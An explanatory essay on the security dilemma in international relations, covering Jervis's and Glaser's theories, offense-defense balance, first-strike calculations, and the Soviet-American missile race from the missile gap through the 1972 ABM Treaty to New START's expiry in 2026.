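# The Security Dilemma and Artificial Intelligence: Precedents from Nuclear and Cyber Competition

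## The security dilemma and Jervis's account of when it is severe

A security dilemma is a situation in which measures that make one state safer make others less safe. A government that fears attack builds warships or missiles. Its neighbor cannot tell what the new weapons are for, feels less safe and builds its own, and the first government ends up facing a better-armed neighbor than before. This can happen even if neither state wants anything the other has. Scholars of international relations have used the idea to explain the outbreak of the First World War, the nuclear strategies of the Cold War and the conflicts in Yugoslavia in the 1990s. It now appears in debates over whether artificial intelligence shortens the warning before an attack, hides a rival's intentions or gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, and whether it may sometimes do the opposite.

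The dilemma arises because no authority stands above states to protect them or to enforce the promises they make one another. Scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a world government rather than disorder. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), the article on which most later work builds, points out that the problem hardly exists inside a country, where a frightened householder can put bars on the windows or move to a safer street without threatening anyone but criminals. States have few measures of that kind. Britain had long needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that big could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Between the world wars Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis did not dispute the sentiment, but the fleet could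 threaten Japan whatever the British intended.

The main difficulty is that, from the outside, a security dilemma can look much like a conflict with a real aggressor. If a neighbor arms because it wants territory, it is only pretending to fear other states' weapons, and the remedy is to be strong enough to stop it. If it arms out of fear, building more weapons in response will frighten it further. The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a state greedy when it wants to expand for reasons other than its own safety. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) applied this distinction to China and Russia, arguing that if they are greedy, the United States should build up its military advantages and show resolve, but if they are insecure, the right policy is much harder to find.

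### Herz and Butterfield

The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He was writing in the early years of the atomic standoff, but he thought the problem was as old as human society. Wherever groups live side by side without being united under a higher authority, each worries that the others will attack or dominate it. Each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. That makes the rest less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on."

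The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a very similar idea at the same time from a different direction. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, Butterfield (1950) observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins, while historians long afterwards often find two sides that were each half right, caught in a predicament that set them at cross-purposes. He thought ordinary greed and stubbornness were enough for this to happen, and that some situations were almost guaranteed to end in terrible conflict even without a villain. His 1951 book *History and Human Relations* was bleaker still. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz and the nuclear age, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats could overcome the suspicion between them, while Herz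 left them more room to do so.

Both men described the security dilemma as always present. Jervis asked, "why are we not all dead?", and answered that the dilemma is much more severe in some circumstances than in others.

### Two games

Jervis began with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if everyone stays at his post. If one man runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, so the only reason to run is the suspicion that somebody else will, but that suspicion is enough. A hunter who voices it makes his companions trust him less, so they become more likely to run, which gives him more reason to run too.

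In the international version, staying at the post means disarming and chasing the rabbit means arming. C stands for cooperating and D for defecting, with a state's own move written first. In the stag hunt, a state ranks the outcomes CC, DC, DD, CD from best to worst, so it most prefers mutual restraint and least prefers disarming while the other side arms. In the prisoner's dilemma, the order is DC, CC, DD, CD. Each side would most like to arm alone, so it has a motive to defect out of greed as well as fear, and in a single play defecting is the only rational move. If the same players expect to meet repeatedly with no fixed end, defecting is no longer necessarily the only rational move, and Jervis could treat both games with the same tools.

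A British army memo of 1903 ranked outcomes this way in assessing whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain built alone, it would gain a "defensive" advantage. If Russia built alone, it would gain an "offensive" one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and ended up in the same position. The memo recommended building. As Jervis noticed, it left out the case in which neither side built.

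Whether two players reach mutual cooperation (CC) depends on the four payoffs and on what each expects the other to do. Jervis thought the most important payoff was CD, the harm a player suffers by cooperating when the other defects. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had revealed its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it claimed a right to supervise the domestic politics of smaller states. The two governments disagreed about how tightly to police Europe largely because a mistake would hurt Austria much more than Britain. A state that can survive being cheated can watch what the other side does before deciding, and its relaxed posture gives the other side less to fear.

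This suggests some practical remedies. Inspection makes trust less risky because it gives warning of a breach. Dividing one large bargain into many small ones also reduces the risk, because each side can see whether the other has kept its word before going further. Direct reassurance can help too. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962, he told Kennedy that the Soviet side understood perfectly well that it could not launch a successful attack on the United States, and so gave him no reason to strike first in self-defense.

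Making war more terrible is a less certain remedy. It encourages caution, but if mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down. No arrangement removes the worry about the future, because leaders cannot bind their successors and a neighbor that is content today may not be in ten years.

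### Offense, defense and the difference between them

The payoffs describe how tempting or frightening each choice is. Jervis then identified two variables that determine whether one state's safety comes at another's expense.

One factor in the severity of the security dilemma is the offense-defense balance, meaning whether it is easier to attack and take from the other side or to protect what one has. Geography and technology both affect this balance. Oceans, mountains and wide buffer zones, for example, slow an attacker. Jervis split the balance into questions about money and timing because they contribute to different dangers.

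The severity of the dilemma depends partly on how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose, hypothetically, that half a dollar is enough. If one side spends 100 dollars, the other restores its safety with 50, the first answers with 25, and the exchange dies out after the two have spent about 200 in total. If it takes a dollar and a half, the replies run 150, 225, 338, and keep growing. Arms races are therefore milder when defense is cheaper than offense, and a small state can feel safe beside a large one.

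The question about timing is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in hand. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, gave the example of a surprise attack that could turn a two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. The surprise gains the attacker very little if conquest requires a three-to-one advantage, but it decides the war if conquest requires only one and a half to one.

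Europe in 1914 is an example of the second danger. Prussia's quick victories in the 1860s and 1870s had convinced statesmen that attackers win, and each army believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. The navies, however, knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns protected a fleet in harbor, so when war broke out they prepared to defend themselves while the armies attacked. The generals were wrong about the advantage of attacking, because trenches and machine guns favored the defender.

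The other variable is distinguishability, or whether observers can tell defensive weapons and postures from offensive ones. When they can, a state can arm for defense without alarming others. Peaceful states can recognize one another by the weapons they buy, a state planning aggression reveals itself by buying offensive weapons, and a ban on such weapons is an obvious treaty for governments to sign.

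Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, without success. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Jervis accepted much of this point. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, a seemingly defensive weapon, to cover its troops. A peaceful state may also want offensive weapons to regain lost territory or help an ally. After the First World War, France could protect its allies in Eastern Europe only by threatening to march into Germany. Still, some measures are clearly defensive. Fortresses cannot advance, and Russia made invasion harder in both directions by laying its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbors'.

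Governments can also use treaties to limit their ability to attack while preserving their ability to defend. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. A Japanese diplomat later described the goal as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." The arrangement held for more than a decade, until Japan decided to pursue aims beyond its own security.

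### How nuclear weapons turn the reading around

A first strike is the opening nuclear attack in a war, and a second strike is the retaliation that follows it. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Counterforce means attacks aimed at the other side's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even in a crisis.

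Jervis argued that nuclear weapons have the same practical effects as a strong defense, even though no country can defend its cities against a large nuclear attack. An attacker can be sure of being destroyed in return, so attacking makes no sense. Security is also cheap. By his figures, deterring a direct attack on the United States took less than one percent of national income. Both superpowers can be secure at once, and neither needs to answer every new missile on the other side, because protecting one's own ability to retaliate costs much less than threatening the other's.

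The everyday meaning of "defensive" therefore no longer holds. Between the wars, most statesmen classed any weapon that threatened civilians as offensive. But when neither side can protect its people, a force that can only destroy cities is defensive, because a government can credibly use it only to retaliate. Any device that would let a state escape retaliation threatens the other side. City defenses would do this, as would missiles accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. That is why Jervis counted city defenses as offensive and why the superpowers came to limit missile defense by treaty. By the same logic, both sides benefit when cities are vulnerable and missiles are well protected. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that it would help both sides if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters.

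The advantage of striking first depends heavily on the accuracy and number of warheads. Suppose each side has 100 land-based missiles, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying one in its silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys 50 and has none left against the 50 that survive. If each missile carries ten warheads, each with its own target, the attacker can destroy all 100 with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. The number of missiles is the same, but an attacker might now win by striking first, which it could not do with single warheads. The figures are invented, but they show why arms controllers disliked missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs).

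Missile submarines come closest to solving the security dilemma. Their missiles can destroy cities in retaliation but are of little use against other submarines, so one side can build as many as it likes without endangering the other's fleet. Technology for hunting submarines does threaten that fleet, and a government that wants to reassure its rival can choose not to develop it.

Jervis saw two problems with this distinction between offensive and defensive forces. The first was that, to protect merchant ships, a navy needs some of the same technology it would use to hunt missile submarines, and it must study that technology to learn whether its own missile submarines are safe. The second was the idea, popular in the 1970s under the American defense secretary James Schlesinger, that a country might fight a nuclear war by limited and selective strikes. If leaders believe that, the forces they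 want for protection look just like the forces they would want for coercion.

### The four worlds

Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds. Jervis described each and, for most, found a historical period that came near it.

| Which has the advantage? | Are offense and defense distinguishable? | What follows | Example | Nuclear version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offense | No | Doubly dangerous: a peaceful state must act like an aggressor to be safe | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | Vulnerable missiles aimed at each other |
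| Defense | No | A security dilemma, but a mild one: restraint can be safe | Most periods of history | Well-protected land missiles, one warhead each |
| Offense | Yes | No security dilemma, but aggression can pay; its preparations give warning | None close enough | Missile submarines, with good means of hunting them |
| Defense | Yes | Doubly stable | Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their weapons | Missile submarines, with no good means of hunting them |

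Europe before 1914 appears twice, with the same weapons. All that separates the most dangerous world from the safest is what generals and ministers believed about the guns they had already bought. Van Evera made this a principle: if leaders think that conquest is easy they will act as though it were, and in his view they have imagined such a world much more often than they have lived in one. Beliefs can mislead in the other direction as well. Jervis thought that the 1950s, when both superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers, would have been more hazardous had their leaders grasped how much they stood to gain by going first. (Analysts disagree about where AI belongs in the table, partly because so much rests on what governments believe it can do.)

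### The fear of being struck first

The danger in the upper row of the table comes down to a simple comparison. Suppose a leader thinks that the other side will attack with probability *p*. Let *b* be the cost of suffering the first blow, and *a* the cost of striking first, including whatever retaliation follows. Waiting costs *b* if the attack comes and nothing if it does not, so on average it costs *p* × *b*. Striking first costs *a* regardless. Striking first therefore looks better when *p* × *b* is greater than *a*, or in other words when

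*p* > *a* / *b*.

Suppose being struck first means a loss of *b* = 100 and striking first means a loss of 60. A leader then has reason to attack only if they believe the other side is more than 60 percent likely to attack. If a new weapon destroys more of the enemy's forces on the ground and reduces the loss from striking first to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 40 percent would have waited before (an expected loss of 40 against 60) but would now strike (40 against 30), even though they are no greedier or more frightened than before.

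The same calculation explains why second-strike capability makes a crisis more stable, because it keeps *a*, the loss from striking first, close to *b*, the loss from being struck first. If the other side's submarines will survive any attack, striking first spares a country almost nothing. If *a* rises to 95 and *b* is 100, the threshold is 0.95, so attacking makes sense only if the country is almost certain that the other side will attack.

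The danger is greater because the other side is doing the same calculation. If a weapon lowers both thresholds to 0.3, each leader has a new reason to think that the other might attack, so each leader's estimate of *p* rises as the threshold falls. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Even Bismarck, who once described preventive war as suicide "from fear of death," also said that no government which thought war inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

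The formula shows the direction of a change's effect but is a poor guide to what anyone will do. It assumes that nothing is lost if peace holds, although waiting may mean political defeat. It allows only two moves, although governments can also talk, move forces to safety or go on alert. It assumes that leaders know *a* and *b*, although nobody knows how well a first strike would work. It keeps *p* fixed, although a government's own behavior changes it. It also assumes that leaders would decide by expected value when millions of lives are at stake, which most of them might refuse to do at any value of *p*.

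### Spirals, deterrence and Glaser's restatement

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two models of hostility. In the spiral model, both states want only security, each reads the other's defensive steps as aggressive, and firmness increases the hostility. In the deterrence model, one state is greedy, takes restraint for weakness, and grows bolder with each concession. The models imply opposite policies, and applying either model to the wrong rival does harm. British leaders in the 1930s, who thought the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and so, in Jervis's judgment, "helped destroy Europe."

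Jervis identified two errors that reinforce each other. A government does not see that its arms alarm others, so when they arm in response, it can explain this only as hostility. These errors are easy to miss because the reasoning seems like common sense. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Senator Tom Connally suggested that a nation not planning aggression had no cause to fear the pact. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said that any nation that objected should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest could only be a sign of aggressive plans.

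In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) examined whether clear-headed leaders could fall into a spiral without such blunders, and found that Jervis had left two gaps.

Jervis argued that a buildup can leave a state worse off than before because others arm in reply. But as Glaser noted, this shows only that the state loses the security it had just gained, after spending money to gain it. For the state to end up in more danger than when it started, something else has to happen. The rival may remain less secure after the exchange, and so see more value in expanding to protect itself. Or the rival may conclude that the state is greedier than it had thought.

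The second gap in Jervis's account is its explanation of why buying weapons makes a rival more suspicious. Jervis wrote that states which cannot read each other's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser called this a logical flaw, since a leader who has learned nothing new has no reason to revise an estimate of the other state's motives. Buying weapons justifies more suspicion only if it gives the rival new information, which it does if a greedy state would be more likely to buy them than a frightened one.

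Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its neighbor is greedy. It believes that a greedy neighbor would buy a new bomber fleet nine times out of ten, while a merely insecure one would do so half the time. If the neighbor buys the bombers, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is greedy to about 31 percent (0.18 divided by 0.58). The estimate rises by about half even though neither government has made a mistake and the neighbor may well be merely insecure. Had both types been equally likely to buy, the estimate would have stayed at 20 percent. If an insecure state would have bought bombers only one time in ten, because cheap and purely defensive weapons were available, the estimate would have risen to about 69 percent. Being able to distinguish offensive from defensive weapons therefore makes purchases more informative, which helps peaceful states that buy defensive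 weapons but makes peaceful states that buy offensive ones look more dangerous.

In this sharper version of Jervis's theory, the offense-defense balance and distinguishability determine how much a state's arms purchases endanger its rival and how much they reveal about its intentions. Misperception can make a spiral worse, but a spiral can occur without it.

### The objections

Randall Schweller, a political scientist and longtime critic of this school, thought the theory starts with the wrong kind of state. In a 1996 article he argued that states that want only security have little to fight about, so a greedy state is usually behind any serious conflict, and a greedy state creates a threat, not a security dilemma. Historians of the 1930s will find this persuasive. Glaser replied that uncertainty about motives is enough to make states compete, even if none of them is greedy. Even a state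 that everyone knew to be peaceful could alarm its neighbors, because a frightened state may start a war to make itself safer. A state can also be both greedy and insecure. Restraint toward such a rival can still be worthwhile if the benefit of reducing its fear outweighs the military strength it gains. Glaser allowed that concessions to a greedy state that already feels safe are always a mistake.

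Schweller's objection therefore limits the theory more than it refutes it. Few real rivals are purely security-seeking or purely expansionist, so it is more useful to ask how much of a rival's behavior fear explains.

According to *Security Seeking under Anarchy* (Taliaferro, 2000), offensive realists hold that anarchy strongly favors expansion, while defensive realists, who build on Jervis, think it does so only under certain conditions. Rosato, taking the offensive realist side, argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) that neither a state's domestic character nor its conduct is a reliable guide to its intentions. He went further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), claiming that great powers are always in the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete, whether military technology favors offense or defense.

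Defensive realists answer that a government that always assumes the worst is also making a mistake, because it provokes rivals it could have lived with. Competition also varies in intensity, as Rosato accepts. For anyone worried about war rather than rivalry, that variation is most of what matters.

*Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006) strengthened the pessimists' case by examining the risks of reassurance. To show that it is harmless, a state usually has to do something that would hurt it if its rival turned out to be an aggressor. This problem remains even in Jervis's safest world. When defense has a large advantage, greedy states buy defensive weapons too, so owning them is not evidence of good intentions, and a state has to make very large concessions before anyone notices. Montgomery concluded that states can reveal good intentions without endangering themselves only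 where offense and defense are distinct and neither has the advantage. If that is right, the safest world keeps the peace by making attack pointless, and its leaders may still distrust each other.

The last dispute is over whether a measurable offense-defense balance exists. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, listed the complaints that weapons are neither offensive nor defensive in themselves, that leaders misread the balance, that defense always has the advantage, and that states create their own advantages to suit their plans. Van Evera had drawn criticism for defining the balance too broadly. He counted technology, doctrine, geography, social structure and diplomacy as parts of it and defined it by how feasible conquest is, which, critics said, made the claim that war is likelier when conquest is easy nearly true by definition.

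The evidence is also mixed. Van Evera tested the theory on Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and found that it held, and that beliefs about the balance mattered even more than the balance itself. This is modest support, because he advocates the theory and chose and coded the three cases himself. James Fearon looked at wars since 1648 and found that their frequency contradicted the standard predictions. He suggested that easy conquest ought to make leaders more careful, since they have more to lose. Van Evera accepted the logic but replied that very few policymakers in history have reasoned that way. Jervis had already admitted a problem with his best example, which is that his theory cannot easily explain why the powers got through several crises before 1914 without a war.

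Lynn-Jones, who edited the journal *International Security* and broadly defended offense-defense theory, proposed giving up the search for one balance that describes a whole era. There may be different balances for the world, a region and a single pair of states. This retreat is sensible, because nobody has found a convincing way to say whether the offense was ahead in Europe in 1740. Whether one nuclear power could destroy another's missiles before launch is a much narrower question, and the two governments can try to answer it by counting warheads, testing their accuracy and tracking submarines.

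## The Soviet-American missile race and the 1972 treaty on missile defense

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet Union launched two Sputnik satellites that autumn. The arms race that followed is a good test of Jervis's theory, because historians can now compare much of what each government feared with what the other actually had.

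### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies judged in 1957 that the Soviet missile program had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. In a later history, the CIA (1975) dated the "missile gap" controversy from that judgment and blamed its length on an information gap "of major proportions." By early 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 35 ICBMs on launchers that summer and 140 to 200 a year later. John Kennedy, running for president, accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the country fall behind.

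Better intelligence, much of it from satellites, settled the matter. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a secret satellite that photographed Soviet territory and dropped its film to earth in a capsule. A year later the agencies' figures for mid-1961 still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a memo that the State Department has published. In September 1961 they agreed on 10 to 25, over the Air Force's objection. That figure comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a declassified intelligence estimate. The Air Force, which would operate America's own ICBMs, held that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963, twice the other agencies' highest forecast. Later evidence put the real number for 1961 below 10.

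The estimate also explained why the Soviets had so few ICBMs. Their first was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and around 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently chosen to build only a handful and move ahead with a smaller successor. In the meantime they bluffed, and according to the estimate, Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength," although most Soviet launchers held medium-range missiles that could reach Europe but not America.

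Boasting is poor evidence of greed by Glaser's test, because a weak state that fears attack has good reason to exaggerate its strength. But American planners still had to prepare for the missiles Khrushchev described.

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. The announcement reassured Americans, but Soviet leaders learned from it that their bluff about missile strength had failed and that the United States probably knew where their few launchers were. The Kennedy administration still went ahead with 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines.

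Khrushchev tried to make up some of the difference cheaply in 1962 by putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. After he had to remove them, the Soviet Union built ICBMs at a pace that carried it past the American total by about 1970. The 1961 estimate had partly anticipated this, stating that Soviet goals would increasingly depend on what the United States did, including how many hardened missile sites it built.

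### Missile defenses and the answer to them

Both governments were also developing defenses against missiles. In the mid-1960s, American satellites photographed the Soviet Union building a ring of interceptors around Moscow and a second set of sites near Tallinn in Estonia. Some American analysts thought the Tallinn sites were the start of a nationwide missile defense, but they turned out to be defenses against aircraft. From above, missile defense and air defense sites looked alike, which illustrates the problem of distinguishability.

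A new weapon took five to ten years to develop, so American planners had to decide how to respond to the Soviet Tallinn system before they knew whether it was a missile defense. One attractive option was to deploy MIRVs, which put several warheads on each missile and would exhaust the defender's interceptors. The Pentagon justified them to Congress partly as insurance against Soviet defenses.

At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that both sides should give up missile defenses. Kosygin was indignant because he thought it was moral to defend one's own people and immoral to threaten someone else's. He was right in the ordinary sense of those words, and Jervis's argument that city defenses are offensive in the nuclear age must have sounded just as strange to many Americans. Three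 months later, McNamara announced a thin missile defense, officially aimed at China.

### The arithmetic of MIRVs

MIRVs changed what a first strike could achieve. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 chance of destroying the missile in the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 destroys about 800 and has no missiles left to use against the other 200.

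If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only 100 missiles to send one warhead at each silo, and again destroys 800 missiles. Another 100 missiles can send a second warhead at each silo. The chance that both warheads miss is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so on average 960 missiles are destroyed and 40 remain.

| Warheads per missile | Warheads aimed at each silo | Missiles the attacker fires | Missiles destroyed | Defender's remaining missiles | Attacker's remaining missiles |
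|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 800 | 200 | 900 |
| 10 | 2 | 200 | 960 | 40 | 800 |

The average number of missiles destroyed by each missile fired is the number of warheads it carries multiplied by the chance that each warhead succeeds. If that chance is 80 percent, a single-warhead missile destroys an average of 0.8 missiles, so the attacker uses up more missiles than it destroys. With ten warheads, each missile fired in the first wave destroys eight. A MIRVed missile is also a more tempting target, because two warheads can eliminate ten. In Jervis's four worlds, putting MIRVs in silos moves land-based missiles from the mild world toward the most dangerous one.

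These figures overstate how well the attack would work. They treat misses as independent, although a design fault could affect every warhead and the first explosion at a silo could wreck the second incoming warhead. They also assume that the defender does not launch on warning, and they leave out the defender's bombers and submarines. Even under these assumptions, the 40 surviving missiles carry 400 warheads, enough to destroy a large country's cities.

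A missile defense changes this last point. A defense that can stop 300 warheads is almost worthless against an undamaged force of 10,000, but it might stop three-quarters of the 400 that survive a first strike. It therefore reduces the damage a country would suffer after striking first by a much larger share than the damage it would suffer if struck first, which makes a frightened leader more likely to attack. An opponent can reasonably fear even a thin defense that could never stop a full attack.

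### What the two sides agreed in 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Moscow on May 26, 1972. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, had no end date and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around the capital and one at a missile field. A 1974 protocol cut this to a single site. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the aim was to prevent a nationwide defense or the basis for one, so the treaty also banned interceptors in space, at sea, in the air and on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, finished the site in 1975 and shut it down within months.

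The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze missile launchers for five years. By the American count, it left the Soviet Union with 1,618 ICBM launchers and the United States with 1,054. It also capped missile tubes on submarines at 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States. Critics in the Senate disliked the unequal totals, but the United States had many more long-range bombers, which the freeze did not cover, and was several years ahead in MIRVs.

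Both sides accepted vulnerability largely because escaping it would have cost more than they were willing to pay. In Jervis's terms, a dollar of offense cost more than a dollar to offset, because an attacker could add warheads and decoys for less than the defender would have to spend on interceptors and radars. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear an American technological lead if the competition continued. The U.S. Senate had nearly stopped Nixon's missile defense program in 1969, and the vice president had to break a tie to save it.

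The two governments agreed that a missile shield was a bad investment, which was enough for a treaty, but this did not mean they had come to believe in mutual vulnerability. Both kept looking for other ways to limit the damage they would suffer in a war. The Soviet Union continued to spend heavily on air defense and shelters, while American planners continued to aim warheads at Soviet missiles and wanted better warheads for the purpose.

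### Counting from space

Neither side would have signed without a way to verify compliance. The Soviet Union had always refused foreign inspectors, and American officials remembered how wrong their estimates of Soviet missiles had been. The satellites that had disproved the missile gap made verification possible. Article XII of the treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, lets each party check the other's compliance using "national technical means" (a diplomatic phrase that covers satellites, radars and listening posts) and forbids interference with them. The parties also promised not to deliberately conceal anything from this monitoring, and they set up a Standing Consultative Commission where they could raise complaints.

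This worked because the agreements limited things that satellites could see. Silos take many months to dig, and radars for missile defense are enormous. Even in 1961, American analysts were confident that they would notice if the Soviet Union began building launchers at 100 or more a year. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in a place where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear it down.

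Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so SALT I limited launchers and not MIRVs. It also left out accuracy, bombers and missiles in storage. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, the clause against concealment did not require either side to change its current construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. The freeze held, but the number of American strategic warheads still roughly doubled in the 1970s. The United States had introduced MIRVs, and the Soviet Union began deploying its own in the middle of the decade, on much larger missiles. By the end of the decade, American strategists worried that these missiles could destroy Minuteman in its silos.

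### Action, reaction and other motives

McNamara gave the best-known explanation of the race in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He argued that each side's build-up triggers a reaction from the other, whatever either intends, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuels the race. He cited his own record as evidence. In 1961 the Soviet Union had few missiles but could have built many, so the United States expanded its own force as insurance and ended up with more missiles than it had planned or needed. The Soviet Union then reacted to that force.

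The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed this account in 1974. He compared old American forecasts with what the Soviet Union had later built, and found that after the missile gap, officials had underestimated Soviet ICBM deployments year after year. American spending on strategic forces had meanwhile fallen. He argued that a country that underestimates its rival and spends less is not racing. Harold Brown, defense secretary under Jimmy Carter, later made the same complaint: when we build, they build; when we cut, they build.

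Other critics pointed to politics within the two governments. The journalist David Halberstam reported that Kennedy once asked McNamara why he wanted 950 Minutemen when the White House staff thought 450 would do as well, and McNamara answered that it was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting murdered. In the Soviet Union, rival missile designers had powerful patrons, and in the 1970s the government settled one of their disputes by deploying both designs.

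The evidence on timing is mixed. If the 1961 estimate was right that work on the second Soviet ICBM began around 1958, the Soviet build-up cannot have started as a response to Kennedy's, though its eventual size may have been one. MIRVs are harder to reconcile with McNamara's argument. They were supposed to counter Soviet defenses, but the United States kept deploying them after the treaty removed most of those defenses. The political scientist Ted Greenwood, in a 1975 history of the program, found that MIRVs had won support because they suited nearly everybody. Air Force planners could cover more targets with them, and McNamara could use them as a reason to refuse more missiles.

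Action and reaction explain part of the race. Each side reacted less to what the other had than to what it might have in ten years, and domestic interests used that uncertainty to argue for large arsenals. The two sides also had aims beyond reacting to each other. American planners wanted counterforce weapons that could limit the damage of a war, and Soviet leaders wanted to be America's equal and never again to back down as they had over Cuba. None of this implies that either side planned an attack, but it does mean that the ABM Treaty could not end the competition just by removing one cause of fear.

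### The end of the limits

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. His administration argued that the Cold War was over and that the country needed a limited defense against states such as North Korea. Russia responded mildly at first. It signed a new treaty on warhead reductions in May 2002 and kept cutting its arsenal for years, which counts against the view that any missile defense must set off a race. But a day after the American withdrawal, Russia dropped out of START II, which would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a hypersonic glider, and presented them as the answer to American defenses.

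The last limits on offensive forces expired in February 2026. New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). It also solved the old problem of counting the warheads under a missile's nose cone by letting inspectors look. Each country could make 18 inspections a year and received data on the other's forces twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

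In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov later said that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that if Washington began adding warheads, Russia could move faster. The offer included no verification, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes, so each side would have to take much of the other's restraint on trust. Satellites can still count silos, but they are no better than in 1972 at counting the warheads inside a missile.

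Another reason American officials let the treaty go was that it did not include China. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, and more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia. The Pentagon believes that the Chinese stockpile tripled from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024 and will pass 1,000 by 2030. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* pointed out that this would require much faster production, with China adding about 75 to 95 warheads a year, compared with about 20 in 2025. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, took the opposite view and doubted that production could slow during a "massive" expansion. As with the missile gap, the argument is about a forecast, but this time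 satellites have photographed the silos, and the uncertainty is over what China will put in them.

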